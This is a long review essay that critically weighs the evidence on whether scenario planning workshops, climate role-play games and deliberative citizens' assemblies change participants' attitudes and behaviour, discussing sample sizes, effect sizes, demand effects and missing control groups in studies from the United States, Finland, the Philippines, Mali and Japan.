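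Unlike the changes in confidence, the changes in experts' choices did not cancel out. Each expert made 13 choices, and the average expert gave up the least flexible option for about two types of infrastructure. This change was modest but practically relevant, and it was in the direction scenario planners hope for.

This result is also the most exposed to the demand effect. The form showed which options were more flexible, and the experts had just spent an afternoon hearing that an investment could be valuable in one future and useless in another, so they could easily have guessed which answers were expected. The statistical test also treated 351 choices by 27 people as if each came from a different person. Counting how many of the 27 moved towards flexibility and how many moved away would be more informative.

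Half of the final choices were still for the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues note that American engineers graded the country's roads as poor and its bridges as mediocre in 2009, so the experts may have thought that something had to be built in any future. Or scenarios may have only limited power to make people prefer flexibility. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that the experts were advisers who would not have to answer for the outcome.

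In their 2026 introduction to the journal issue on scenario planning, Chermack and colleagues, who include Phadnis, cite this research to support a somewhat broader claim, that scenario planning helps leaders develop more flexible strategies. The experts in Study III chose more flexible options on a form at the end of a workshop, which is encouraging, but they were not developing a strategy.

### The Colorado State studies

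Thomas Chermack directs the Scenario Planning Institute at Colorado State University. He and his colleagues have run scenario projects in many American organisations and surveyed the participants before and after. They use Chermack's version of the method used at Shell. The research team writes the scenarios, and participants comment on the drafts.

The largest changes are in decision-making style. In *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style* (2016), Bodin, Chermack and Coons surveyed 170 participants in scenario planning and a comparison group of 44 people who did not take part. Respondents used a scale from 1 to 5 to rate 25 statements about how they make decisions. In this survey, an intuitive style means relying on hunches and feelings, and a dependent style means looking to other people for advice.

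| Style | Participants, before and after | Comparison group, before and after | Participants' effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 → 2.71 | 2.97 → 2.96 | 1.31 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 → 4.02 | 2.68 → 2.66 | 1.51 |
| Dependent | 2.85 → 3.57 | 2.89 → 2.96 | 1.03 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 → 1.67 | 2.31 → 2.77 | 0.73 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 → 1.85 | 3.01 → 2.94 | 0.73 |

These are very large effects. Bodin and colleagues predicted the direction of all five and see the shift from rational to intuitive decisions as a success, because people who decide rationally may overlook good options while looking for a single best one. But the rational scale consists of statements such as "I plan my important decisions carefully". If participants really went from mostly agreeing with such statements to mostly disagreeing, their employers might reasonably be unhappy with the result.

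More likely, participants started to describe themselves differently. The survey is meant to measure habits, but they retook it at the end of the scenario work, before they had much chance to form new ones. They had also just spent several sessions with people who value imagination and distrust linear thinking. A manager who used to call her feel for the market "analysis" may now call it "intuition" and still make the same decisions.

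The comparison group has limited value. Its members were people willing to fill in both surveys, and they began 0.8 of a point lower than the participants on the rational scale. Of those who gave details, 41% had been with their organisation for more than ten years, compared with 13% of the participants, and 48% were line workers, compared with 17%. Their avoidant score also rose by nearly half a point although they had not taken part, which shows that these scores can change that much without any intervention.

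The paper is also inconsistent about its design. The title refers to four companies but the text to ten organisations, and Bodin and colleagues list the lack of a control group as a limitation although they report results for one. The shift may still be real, and a 2008 study by Chermack and Kim Nimon also found that participants became more intuitive. But the two studies used the same questionnaire and much the same method, so both have the weaknesses of that approach.

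*The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility* (Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues, 2019) found almost no change in perceptions of organisational agility, meaning how quickly and flexibly an organisation responds to change. The study surveyed 42 people in four organisations at the start and end of projects that lasted about four months. It had no comparison group. On a scale from 0 to 6, none of the four averages changed by more than 0.11 points, and the p-values ranged from 0.33 to 0.64. The paper reports a medium effect size of 0.51 for one of the four, but the published average and standard deviation give an effect size of about 0.15.

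A study of 42 people has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.44, so it can easily miss a small one. But it would very likely have detected a change as large as the ones in decision style, and its confidence intervals rule out average changes of much more than a third of a point. Chermack and colleagues add that participants had not had time to apply what they had learned. That is fair, since sending some managers to a few workshops doesn't by itself make a company more agile, and the same point applies to decision habits.

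The result also helps check for the demand effect. If participants had simply given the answers they thought their hosts wanted, they should have rated their organisations as more agile too. But they may have been more willing to inflate ratings of themselves than of their employers.

Other results in the series contradict that explanation. Haeffner, Leone and colleagues (2012), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions of Learning Organization Characteristics*, surveyed 133 people in ten companies and found that ratings of how well the company learns and adapts rose on six of seven scales. Chermack, Coons and colleagues (2015), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Perceptions*, compared how supportive of creativity people found their workplace in four organisations that did scenario planning and four similar ones that did not. Some ratings changed significantly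 only in the organisations that did scenario planning. This comparison is better than most, but the organisations that took up scenario planning may also have been changing in other ways.

A further study of four organisations found that participants rated their own emotional intelligence, roughly the ability to recognise and manage feelings, more highly afterwards. The researchers advised interpreting this result cautiously. People who have spent weeks listening to their colleagues may well feel more perceptive, but colleagues' ratings or a test with right answers would be better evidence of actual improvement.

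### Many outcomes, many chances

The more outcomes researchers test, the more likely they are to find an effect where there is none. A test at the usual threshold of 0.05 gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing has changed. The studies of decision style, agility and learning used 16 scales between them. If scenario planning affected none of these and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would be 56% (1 − 0.95¹⁶).

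The series also covers other outcomes. Pearson, Fowler and colleagues (2020) examined how engaged people felt in their work. In *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of conversation quality and engagement*, Veliquette, Coons and colleagues (2012) repeated an earlier study because the earlier sample was small. A reader who picks out the most impressive result from such a series will probably overestimate the effects of scenario planning.

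Even so, the strongest results are unlikely to be due to chance. The probability of six or more false positives on seven independent scales is about one in ten million. Scores on all five decision styles also changed. Something systematic must have affected the answers. It could be a real benefit, the demand effect, a good mood or some mixture of the three, any of which would change scores on several scales at once.

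Researchers can learn more from self-ratings by varying the scenarios. In her doctoral thesis, *Crafting the “Myths of the Future”*, Coons (2019) wrote scenarios of high and low quality and asked readers how far they felt drawn into the story and how realistic it seemed. Writing quality and workshop participation both affected the ratings. If all readers are equally keen to please, politeness alone can't explain a difference between the ratings of good and bad scenarios. However, readers can feel drawn into a story without changing their beliefs.

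### Workshops with an AI assistant

*Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking* (Wu, 2025) compared four-hour scenario workshops with and without generative AI in three Taiwanese companies. Ten managers in one company used whiteboards and sticky notes. In the other two, 22 managers used an assistant built on Google's Gemini, which helped organise the brainstorming and draft the scenarios.

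The managers with the assistant rated the workshop a better use of their time, at an average of 4.41 against 3.40. In their workshops, they listed an average of 25.5 outside forces that might affect the company, against 14 in the conventional workshop, and 12.5 strategic options against 7. This isn't strong evidence that the managers thought more broadly, because language models are good at producing long lists.

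Wu also used the same decision-style survey as Bodin and colleagues. Intuitive scores rose by more than a point in both groups. Rational scores fell by 0.93 in the conventional workshop and by 0.28 in the one with the AI assistant, and Wu concludes that AI helps to preserve analytical rigour. The p-value Wu gives for this, 0.043, comes from a test of whether the AI group's own score fell. Testing the difference between the two groups, using the published figures, gives a p-value of about 0.01, which supports the claim better.

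Everyone in the conventional group worked for the same company, so a duller facilitator or more tired managers there could have produced the same results. There was also no comparison group without a workshop, so the study can't show whether either version changed anyone's decision style.

Some of the numbers also need checking. Wu reports that managers with the assistant were significantly more satisfied with the insights they produced (p = 0.040), but the published averages and standard deviations give a p-value of about 0.10. Both groups' starting averages on all five decision styles are within 0.1 points of those Bodin and colleagues found among American employees. With only ten people in each group, chance would normally produce larger differences. There is no obvious explanation for the resemblance, and it would be unwise to rely on these results until someone has repeated the study.

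Better evidence on AI-assisted workshops may take some time. Chermack and colleagues write that several papers on AI submitted to their 2026 journal issue did not get through editing and review, and they call the subject under-explored.

### What case studies leave out

In *Participatory Methods in Corporate Foresight*, Delhaes, Vieira and colleagues (2025) reviewed case studies published from 2003 to 2023 to see how companies involve people in foresight. They found a varied and growing literature, but few of the studies fully describe how people took part or why the organisers arranged it that way. They propose reporting guidelines so that other researchers can repeat the studies.

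This makes it hard to explain why one workshop appears to change people and another doesn't. The experts in the freight workshops read scenarios that researchers had already written, while the participants in the Colorado State projects helped shape theirs over several meetings. Either approach might work better, but researchers can only find out if they record who attended, what they did and how long they spent.

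## Environmental scenario workshops and climate role-play games

Organisers of environmental workshops often hope for more than companies do, wanting participants to feel able to influence the future and then to manage their land or fishery differently. Elise Boulding, who ran visioning workshops on peace in the 1980s, was convinced that taking part had a "psychologically empowering effect". Armanto (2024), in *Futures participation as anticipatory practice*, quotes her and notes that researchers have rarely examined this assumption in detail.

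### A day with Finnish farmers

Armanto studied two one-day workshops on climate-wise farming, which means cutting a farm's emissions and preparing it for a changing climate. They took place in southern Finland in November 2017, as part of a Natural Resources Institute Finland project. The organisers advertised in local newspapers, and anyone could attend. Of the 47 participants, 23 were farmers, and the rest included farm advisers, researchers and students.

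Participants first imagined their own future 20 years ahead. After talks by a futures researcher and a farmer, they returned to what they had imagined to see whether anything had changed. Groups of four to six then explored the consequences of climate-wise farming, sketched the future they hoped for and listed actions that might lead to it.

To see whether participants changed, Armanto had them fill in the futures consciousness scale, a questionnaire about how a person relates to the future, shortly before the workshop and again two weeks afterwards. Its five dimensions are long-term perspective, belief in one's own influence, openness to alternatives, understanding of how systems connect, and concern for others. People rate statements such as "I think about how things might be in the future" from 1 to 5.

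Only 26 of the 47 answered both times. Their total scores did not change significantly (p = 1.00), nor did their scores on any of the five dimensions.

A p-value of 1.00 means that upward and downward moves balanced almost exactly, which could happen by chance even if the workshops had a small real effect. With 26 pairs of answers, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.55 (2.8 / √26), where d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the individual changes. It would usually miss anything much smaller. To detect an effect of 0.2 as reliably, Armanto would have needed 196 pairs, or about 15 workshops of this size at the same response rate.

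The result is still evidence against large effects. The best estimate is close to zero, with a margin of roughly 0.4 either way, so a change as large as the smallest one Bodin and colleagues reported in decision styles is very unlikely here.

Scores may have moved in opposite directions at the two workshops. The median rose from 3.75 to 3.89 at one and fell from 4.25 to 3.94 at the other. But only seven people from the second workshop answered twice, and a small group that starts unusually high will often score lower the next time by chance.

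Armanto also counted how many people agreed with each statement. Agreement rose on all five statements about personal influence, from a combined 73 of 130 answers to 82, and on one statement about systems, from 14 people to 20. She takes this as a sign that workshops could help in these two areas, but notes that the counts do not demonstrate that individuals changed.

They are weak evidence even for that potential. In the most favourable case, six people came to agree with the systems statement and nobody changed in the opposite direction, which would give a p-value of about 0.03. If the 16 statements were independent, the probability of at least one p-value that low by chance alone would be about 40%.

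Three of the questionnaire's five dimensions were unreliable at first, meaning that answers to statements on the same theme were inconsistent. Armanto made two of them reliable by dropping a statement from each, and reduced the third, long-term perspective, to a single statement. Before the workshop, 25 of 26 participants already agreed with that statement, which left almost no room for improvement. She also suggests that the scale rests on fairly stable personality traits, which a one-day workshop is unlikely to change.

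### What the farmers said later

Three months after the workshops, Armanto sent open questions to the 23 farmers, and 13 replied. She then interviewed six of them. In these responses, the workshops seem to have had a much greater effect. One farmer said the workshop had made them think further ahead about the farm's future. Another had become less negative, explaining that thinking about problems alone or with like-minded people makes everything "blurry and gloomy". A third contrasted the company of others with "100 ha of solitude".

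Armanto groups how the six used the experience into five activities: they weighed up alternatives, widened their perspective, worked out where they were heading, developed the farm and connected with other people. One wanted to find a direction and pursue it at full speed, but was afraid of borrowing a million and being tied to the choice for 30 years.

These answers don't necessarily contradict the questionnaire results. A farmer can learn something about soil, or feel less alone, without becoming more future-minded in general. The scale measures only that general disposition, and its statements don't mention farming or climate as such, so it was a rather indirect measure of what a day on climate-wise farming might teach.

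However, the interviews are poor evidence that the workshops changed the farmers. Farmers have to weigh up alternatives every year, and nobody had interviewed these six beforehand about how they did it. One said they try out all sorts of scenarios in their head, perhaps too many, which sounds like an old habit. Armanto chose interviewees whose written answers raised further questions, so they are unlikely to be typical of the 23. She had also met them several times and visited their homes, which probably made them more open but may also have made them kinder about the workshop.

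Armanto says that the follow-up answers and interviews describe possible uses of the experience but don't prove a direct impact. Her study supports the modest claim that some farmers remembered the day and connected it with their work. Any general increase in participants' future-mindedness was too small to detect with 26 questionnaires.

### A bigger shift among Filipino pupils

Richter, Sumeldan and colleagues (2021), in *Co-created Future Scenarios as a Tool to Communicate Sustainable Development*, did find a change on a similar measure. They worked with 109 pupils aged 12 to 18 in Taytay, a coastal town on the Philippine island of Palawan. The researchers and 23 local stakeholders had written three stories about a local family 15 years in the future. In the worst case, the coral was dead and children were malnourished, while in the best, the town had restored its mangroves and fished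 sustainably. In the third story, present trends continued, including illegal fishing.

The pupils filled in a questionnaire in the morning and then split into three groups, one for each story. A researcher read the story aloud, and the pupils spent two hours discussing and drawing it. Then they answered the questions again.

The pupils' intention to do more for their community's sustainability rose from 4.21 to 4.53 on a five-point scale. Consideration of future consequences, a measure of how much people let distant outcomes guide their current actions, rose from 3.72 to 3.95. Hope, a sense of empowerment and anger also increased. The pupils did not feel significantly more responsible for their community's problems or more attached to the place.

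The study had no group without a scenario, but the three stories allow a partial comparison. Intentions rose among pupils who drew the best or the worst case and did not change among those who drew the continuation of present trends. All three groups spent the same two hours drawing with friends, so enjoying the session can't by itself explain the difference. Each story had only one researcher and one classroom, however, so the difference could still come from either of those.

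Consideration of future consequences is harder to interpret because it rose in all three groups. Richter and colleagues argue that thinking about any future can shift what psychologists have regarded as a stable trait, and that a few hours may produce a change that otherwise takes a major life event. They also argue that the differences between stories rule out the creative, social activity as the cause. That reasoning works for intentions but not for this measure, on which the stories did not differ. Drawing for two hours, answering the same questions a second time or wanting to please the visitors would have raised scores in every group.

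The paper also suggests that the pupils' intentions rose because they became more concerned about future consequences. Its evidence is that the rise disappeared once the analysis controlled for how much each pupil considered the future at the start. But the exercise can't have worked by changing a level measured before it began. The two measures also overlap. In the paper's examples, the statement about future consequences is that the pupil wants to do more work that helps the community, and the statement about intentions is the same with "to be sustainable" added.

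Sample size explains only part of the difference between Finland and the Philippines. The published statistics imply that the pupils' consideration of future consequences rose by roughly d = 0.55, calculated in the same way as for the farmers, and Armanto's study would have had about an 80% chance of detecting a change that large. Timing seems a likelier explanation. Richter and colleagues surveyed the pupils again within minutes of the exercise, in a school with the facilitators still present, and did not return to see whether the change lasted. Armanto waited two weeks and surveyed adults online. Teenagers may also be easier to influence, and Richter and colleagues warn against generalising to other ages.

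### Mali, one year on

Totin, Butler and colleagues, in *Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, looked for changes in behaviour as well as outlook. In August 2015, 38 people met for two days in Koutiala, a farming district in southern Mali. They included farmers, village leaders, journalists and extension officers (government advisers who bring new techniques to farmers). They ranked the forces that might shape local farming by 2030, and four groups each wrote a scenario based on the most uncertain and influential forces. The workshop was part of an international research programme aimed at getting climate change into district and national plans.

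Twelve months later, the researchers interviewed 26 of the 38 for about 25 minutes each. Most of the others had moved away and could not be reached. The interviewers asked about four outcomes that scenario researchers often promise and coded the transcripts for evidence of each.

| Outcome | Interviewees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| New or closer relationships | 24 (92%) | A participant and a journalist now put farming advice on local radio |
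| Learning from other kinds of people | 17 (65%) | A farmer began using a mobile weather service |
| Changed practice | 16 (62%) | Farmers planted trees and recycled household waste |
| Understanding of systems | 4 (15%) | An NGO worker stopped blaming poor harvests on rainfall alone |

The figure for changed practice is the most interesting, because most studies of workshops examine only what people think. However, it depends heavily on counting planning as a change in practice. Totin and colleagues classify ten of the 16 changes as planning ahead and anticipating, five as new day-to-day practices and one as a change in norms and routines. If planning ahead counts as thinking, the share who did something different falls to six of 26, or 23%. That may be too strict, since planning can be practical. When the rains are late, one farmer now reschedules the work and sows varieties that ripen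 quickly instead of worrying.

Twelve participants were not interviewed, so the share of the whole workshop that changed their practice could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 12 did, to 74%, if all of them did.

It is unclear whether the workshop caused the changes, because Totin and colleagues had no earlier interviews and no comparison group. They acknowledge that other projects in the district were already promoting the recycling of household waste. A farmer who began composting that year might have heard about it from several organisations, but would probably credit the workshop when an interviewer from the scenario project asked what it had changed.

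Some of the examples are still convincing because they are so specific that interviewees seem unlikely to have invented them to please an interviewer. An artists' association expanded its core team from eight local people to 15, and one member said this was partly because the collective thinking at the workshop had impressed him. A village chairperson and an extension officer settled their dispute over a piece of land after spending two days in the same room.

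But the scenarios seem to have had little to do with several of the benefits. One participant learned to treat leaf-eating insects with a mixture of chilli, onion and lemongrass. Two people on the same project met for the first time and now ring each other for advice. Any two-day meeting of farmers and officials might have had the same results. A fair test of the scenarios would need a second group that discussed farming for two days without them.

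What participants report learning may also be wrong. One journalist had thought that felling trees was the major cause of climate change, and learned from other participants that pollution from the cotton factories and abuse of farmland also contribute. Totin and colleagues count this change of belief as learning, but nobody checked whether participants understood the climate more accurately when they left than when they arrived.

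The result for systems understanding probably reflects the interviews more than the workshop. All four interviewees with post-secondary education showed it, and none of the other 22 did. Totin and colleagues think schooling may help people think in systems, but also that others may have changed without being able to put it into words. The second explanation seems at least as likely. A farmer who deals with rain, soil, seed and credit every season presumably understands that they are connected, but may not describe this in the abstract terms that researchers listen for.

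### Why the changes stayed individual

The programme's larger aim was to change plans and policies, but after a year Totin and colleagues found no sign that it had. Nearly everyone at the workshop worked at village or district level and no one came from national government, so the network the participants built did not reach the people who make national policy. Some participants complained that they could not even keep in touch with each other. The programme team, not the participants, later used the results to brief members of parliament.

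Two days was also very little time. According to work in Indonesia that Totin and colleagues cite, getting climate change into development planning takes five to ten years of repeated activities, of which scenario planning is only one. This is plausible, but it makes the claim that scenarios help almost impossible to test, because if policy changes after ten years of meetings, pilot projects and lobbying, no one will be able to tell what the two days of scenarios contributed.

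*Can scenario planning catalyse transformational change?*, ASSAR's short brief on the study, opens by saying that participatory scenario planning could be vital for triggering collective change, but the same page reports limited evidence of such change. An official who read only the first line would think much better of the method than the interviews justify.

### Who learns, and what

Learning is the benefit organisers report most often. *Applying pedagogical theories to understand learning in participatory scenario planning* (Poskitt, Waylen and Ainslie, 2021) reviewed 30 published environmental cases, 23 of which reported that participants had learned. The true rate may well be lower, because the researchers chose these 30 from a longer list as the most informative, and many of the papers were written by people who had helped to run the workshops.

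In their explanation, people learn when they talk to someone who knows more than they do about a particular thing. A smallholder may know more than a climate scientist about rainfall in her village, while the scientist knows more about the atmosphere. A scenario gives them something to work on together, and a facilitator keeps the conversation going with questions. Most of this would apply to any good seminar, but on this account scenarios also give people a structured reason to state their assumptions about the future, where others can question them.

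For his doctoral thesis, *Investigating the benefits of Participatory Scenario Planning for tackling social-ecological problems*, Poskitt (2017) observed two workshops and interviewed 13 participants from each. One, on food security in Tanzania, packed a lot into two days in a hot, crowded room. The other, on hopeful futures for southern Africa, lasted four days in a five-star hotel. All 26 interviewees seemed to have learned something, but what they learned varied a good deal.

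In Tanzania, 12 of the 13 participants said they had learned the value of scenario planning, which was new to all 12. One of them told Poskitt, "Scenario planning is a panacea." The one participant who did not mention it had been to such a workshop before. Only seven described learning something new about a specific topic, such as the different nutritional needs of younger and older schoolchildren.

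What participants learned about specific topics depended heavily on the material the facilitators gave them. In the southern African workshop, each group received three small real-life initiatives and imagined how they might grow. All four people who said they had learned about artificial intelligence had been in a group that discussed it. Experts learned less that was new. Although the workshop was meant to unsettle people's assumptions, a professor said that the scenarios matched a book she was about to publish and that she left even more convinced that her work was relevant.

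At least one participant's preferences clearly changed. A social entrepreneur from a poor community had regarded environmental causes as a luxury in a country where people go hungry. After the workshop she said she would now put money into them, because without a liveable world there would be no small businesses to support. Organisers hope for this sort of change, but she only stated an intention, and Poskitt does not record whether she invested anything.

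The organisers may have benefited most. In the week after the southern African workshop, the facilitators met to share what they had learned, and found that very different participants had similar ideas about a just and sustainable future. One experienced practitioner told Poskitt that facilitators often learn more from participants than participants learn from them. Another thought that community leaders in his workshop had changed more than ordinary participants. Poskitt argues that people learn most when the discussion is relevant to their interests and the process seems fair to them, and that those with less power can find the discussion less relevant and the process less fair.

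The organisers in Tanzania had also wanted to inform the government's five-year development plan. They invited officials who were working on it, but most could not come, and the people who came had no say over the plan. Eighteen months later, one facilitator could see no influence on the plan. In southern Africa, where the official aim was to learn and imagine, five of the 13 interviewees were disappointed that nothing practical had resulted, and one asked what her group's scenario meant "on a Monday morning".

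Published cases show the same gap between producing responses and carrying them out. In 24 of the 30 cases that Poskitt reviewed, the workshop was expected to produce responses to an environmental problem, and 23 of those reported that it had. None reported that anyone had carried the responses out. Some responses may have been carried out after the papers appeared, but when Poskitt asked practitioners what had happened next, most could only guess.

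Interviews like these can reveal things that no one thought to put on a questionnaire, such as the professor's growing confidence in her own ideas, but they are a much worse way to measure how many people changed, or by how much. Poskitt asked participants directly whether their understanding had changed, which encourages them to say yes. Armanto's study is unusual because it used both interviews and a scale to assess the same workshops, and the interview results were considerably more favourable.

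### How rarely anyone checks

*Participatory scenario planning in place-based social-ecological research* (Oteros-Rozas, Martín-López and colleagues, 2015) compared 23 projects from six continents, using a 75-question survey completed by the projects' own researchers. The typical project ran for a year, held three workshops and involved about 50 people, but 20 of the 23 did not formally evaluate their outcomes.

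Eleven projects monitored their effects in some way, eight of them only while the project was running. The same research team ran all three that continued afterwards. Fifteen projects evaluated how well the process had gone, mostly through interviews and surveys. The usual reason for not doing more was a lack of time, staff or money, and 11 projects described the method itself as expensive. In two cases the researchers did not consider monitoring necessary or important to their goals.

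Oteros-Rozas and colleagues report strong evidence of long-term impact in only two projects, in Indonesia and Papua New Guinea, both of which had carried out a formal evaluation. They suggest that the other projects might have found deeper effects if they had evaluated their work properly. Another possible explanation is that a team with years of funding and close local ties is more likely both to achieve something and to be around to measure it. The same two researchers supplied the information on both projects, so the people who judged the evidence to be strong had a stake in that judgement.

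The sample is not representative either, because it began with a group of colleagues at a conference, who then asked other colleagues. Researchers who join a review of their own method are probably more reflective than average, so evaluation may be even rarer elsewhere.

### Climate role-play games

Studies of climate role-play games have much larger samples, partly because the same game can be repeated in classrooms around the world. The best studied is World Climate, in which players act as delegates to the United Nations climate negotiations. Each delegation decides how far to cut its emissions, and a facilitator enters the pledges into a computer model that projects the resulting warming. The first pledges usually fall well short of the goal, so the players negotiate again.

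Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues (2018), in *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action*, surveyed more than 2,000 people before and after 39 role-play sessions in eight countries. Afterwards, players knew more about the causes and effects of climate change, felt more urgency and more hope, and expressed a stronger intention to act. Americans who opposed government regulation of markets, a group that tends to be sceptical about climate change, gained as much as other Americans.

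The gain in knowledge is probably the most trustworthy of these results, because questions about how the climate works have right answers, and a player can't get them right just by wanting to please the host. Testing knowledge is also a better measure than asking people whether they learned something, as both Poskitt and Totin and colleagues did. In Mali, such a test would have shown whether the journalist's new account of climate change was an improvement.

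Greater urgency was associated with a stronger intention to act, but greater knowledge was not. Rooney-Varga and colleagues see this as evidence against the common idea that people fail to act because they lack information. It fits the results from Palawan, where the two emotional stories raised intentions and the more neutral one did not. Mood could also explain the pattern. Urgency and intention are both self-ratings from the same form, so someone in an agreeable or excited mood will mark both higher. A knowledge score is less sensitive to mood, and would be less closely related to intention for that reason alone.

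The large sample makes chance an unlikely explanation for the gains, but it doesn't solve the other problems of a before-and-after study. With 2,000 pairs of answers, even an effect of d = 0.06 would usually be statistically significant, though it would hardly matter. The study had no control group. Sessions normally end with a discussion of how the players feel and what they could do about climate change, which makes it fairly clear which answers the hosts would welcome. The survey recorded people's intentions on the day of the session, not what they did in the following months.

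*Role-play simulations for climate change adaptation education and engagement* (Rumore, Schenk and Susskind, 2016) draws partly on a project in four coastal New England towns, where more than 500 people played games about local risks such as flooding. Players took the roles of officials and residents in a fictional town much like their own and had to agree on what to do. The researchers surveyed players before and after the games and interviewed some of them later. They conclude that the games improved people's understanding of climate adaptation and their ability to work on it together.

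The local setting is an advantage over World Climate because a resident who has argued over a sea wall in a game may face the same argument at a town meeting, while hardly anyone who plays a UN delegate will ever become one. Playing someone else's role could also help, if a homeowner who has defended the town's budget for an hour finds it easier to see the treasurer's point of view.

The surveys can't separate that benefit from the effect of the local projections that players also received. The researchers could have tested this by giving some residents the same projections in an ordinary talk of the same length. If both groups became equally concerned about flooding but only the players became more willing to compromise, the role-play would explain the willingness to compromise but not the concern.

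## Controlled studies of deliberation about the long term

Studies of deliberative panels are often better designed than studies of scenario workshops. Organisers usually recruit panel members by lot, and some researchers also survey a control group or randomly assign participants to exercises. Much of this work measures political attitudes, such as trust in government, but some of it tests whether a day of discussion makes people care more about the distant future.

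### What a lottery can and can't do

Inviting people by lottery produces a more varied group than advertising in a newspaper, but it doesn't remove self-selection, because people can decline. For the Satakunta2050 Citizens' Assembly in south-west Finland, organisers posted a survey to a random sample of 6,000 residents (Kulha, Leino and colleagues, 2021, *For the Sake of the Future*). About 1,050 replied and 281 volunteered, but only 55 took part after the pandemic had delayed the meeting and moved it online. These participants made up less than 1% of the original sample, and people with university degrees were overrepresented among them.

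*Deliberative mini-publics as learning schools for democracy*, a study of a Polish citizens' assembly (a type of deliberative panel, or "mini-public"), raises a similar concern. It found that participants who were dissatisfied with politics or held radical views responded much like everyone else. This may be because such panels tend to recruit people who are already interested in politics and so have less room to change.

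A lottery is more useful to researchers when it decides who takes part, because they can then compare similar people. *The Effects of Participating in Government-Led Citizens’ Assemblies* (2026) used the random selection of members for Lisbon's citizens' assembly to make this comparison. Two full days of discussion increased participants' knowledge of the issue and the importance they gave it. Participants also came to believe more strongly that government responds to citizens, but they did not become more confident in their own political abilities or better at recognising how hard collective decisions are. The researchers compared participants' answers with other people's and with their own earlier ones, according to an earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Participatory Democracy on Political Attitudes*.

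This is much stronger evidence than a survey of volunteers before and after a workshop. The demand effect could still explain some of the result, since the local government hosted the participants for two days and they may have been reluctant to call it unresponsive afterward.

Reviews of the wider literature differ in tone. In *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy*, van der Does and Jacquet reviewed 60 studies published from 1999 to 2018, looking for long-term effects on participants and any effects on people who did not attend. They judged the evidence for most of these effects tentative. People Powered, an organisation that promotes participatory democracy, is more enthusiastic. Its brief on 66 studies from 24 countries concludes that citizens' assemblies improve participants' political knowledge, skills and sense of influence, according to BCSDN's summary, *Research shows citizens’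 assemblies strengthen democratic participation*.

These conclusions are compatible, because people can learn a lot in a weekend and forget it within months. But the number of positive studies doesn't show how large the effects are, and it can be misleading if researchers are less likely to publish studies that found no effect (publication bias).

### An assembly about 2050

The Satakunta assembly's task was to help the regional council draft its strategy for 2050. Kulha and colleagues randomly assigned the 55 participants to ten groups, which met on Zoom for four hours to discuss the region's goals.

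Before the discussion, five of the groups listened to a recording that told them to imagine travelling to 2050 without ageing. They pictured their home surroundings and what they would read in the news, then wrote down their thoughts and feelings. The recording also asked what people in 2050 would want people in 2020 to do. The other five went straight into an ordinary discussion.

Everyone answered a survey a week before the assembly and the same questions again on the day.

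| Question | Scale | Time-travel groups | Ordinary groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan mainly for present (0) or future (10) inhabitants? | 0–10 | 5.41 → 6.26 | 6.08 → 6.85 |
| I try to see things from future generations' perspective | 0–1 | 0.44 → 0.54 | 0.52 → 0.52 |
| Today's voters should accept a lower standard of living for future generations | 0–1 | 0.45 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.51 |
| I would pay more tax for future generations | 0–1 | 0.26 → 0.26 | 0.31 → 0.37 |
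| Choice of flood protection that favours the next generation | 0–1 | 0.41 → 0.43 | 0.42 → 0.36 |

Participants' views changed most clearly on whom the region should plan for. The overall average rose by 0.81 points, an effect size of roughly 0.4, estimated from the published significance levels in the same way as for the Finnish farmers.

The time travel exercise seems to have added almost nothing to this increase, since the average rose by 0.85 points with it and 0.77 without it. But the assembly was too small to be sure. If individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2 points, which fits the published results, the margin of error on the 0.08-point difference is about 1.1 points either way. Even if the exercise had doubled or cancelled the effect of an ordinary discussion, the study would probably not have detected it.

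Participants in the time-travel groups did come to agree more with the statement about taking future generations' perspective. However, they had just taken that perspective on instruction, so the statement had become truer of them even if their habits were unchanged. Kulha and colleagues also note that the statement closely resembles the exercise. These groups also happened to start lower, and they finished about level with the others. They rated taking a future generation's perspective as slightly less easy than the ordinary groups did. This may be chance, or they may have found it harder because they had actually tried.

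Willingness to make sacrifices rose slightly, from 0.76 to 0.82 out of 2 on the combined score for the statements on tax and living standards. There was no sign that time travel contributed to the increase.

In the flood question, which was the most concrete, participants chose between three plans that would each prevent 30 destructive floods. The first would prevent 20 in this generation and 10 in the next, the second 10 in this generation and 20 in the next, and the third all 30 in the next generation. Participants' choices barely changed, and Kulha and colleagues conclude that deliberation does not necessarily make people more willing to sacrifice when generations' interests conflict.

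That conclusion is reasonable, but the question is a strange test of fairness. All the plans prevent the same number of floods, so someone who cares equally about both generations has no reason to prefer one over another. Participants' average score before the assembly was 0.42, which means they were already choosing to prevent about 18 floods for the next generation and 12 for their own. They may have seen no reason to favor the next generation even more.

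The timing of the questions may also have affected the results. Participants answered part of the second survey during the break and the rest at the end. The number of answers to each question suggests that they answered the questions about floods, sacrifices and perspective during the break, when much of the discussion was still to come. The question about whom to plan for seems to have come at the end, which might be one reason its answers changed the most.

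### Speaking for people who aren't born yet

The recording in Satakunta was a light version of Future Design, a method developed in Japan, notably by the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo. SOIF's *The Promise of Future Design* describes the method as using role play between generations to change how people think about and act towards future generations. In fuller versions, some participants form an "imaginary future generation", speaking as people who live decades from now, and negotiate with participants who speak for the present.

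Research on other groups gives the idea some support. Kulha and colleagues describe a deliberation experiment on immigration in which having an immigrant in the small group helped shift views in favour of immigration. Future people can't attend a meeting, so in Future Design someone else speaks for them.

In *Negotiating with the future*, Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues (2016) had students at Kochi University of Technology negotiate over real money in groups of three. Five groups formed a chain, with each group representing a generation. The first group chose between 3,600 yen (Option A) and 2,700 yen (Option B) and decided how to share the money among its members. If they chose A, both amounts fell by 900 yen for the next group, but if they chose B, the amounts stayed the same.

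Five groups that always chose B would get 2,700 yen each, or 13,500 yen in total. Five groups that always chose A would get 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, or 9,000 yen in total. Every group still earned more by choosing A, and later groups could not punish or reward earlier ones.

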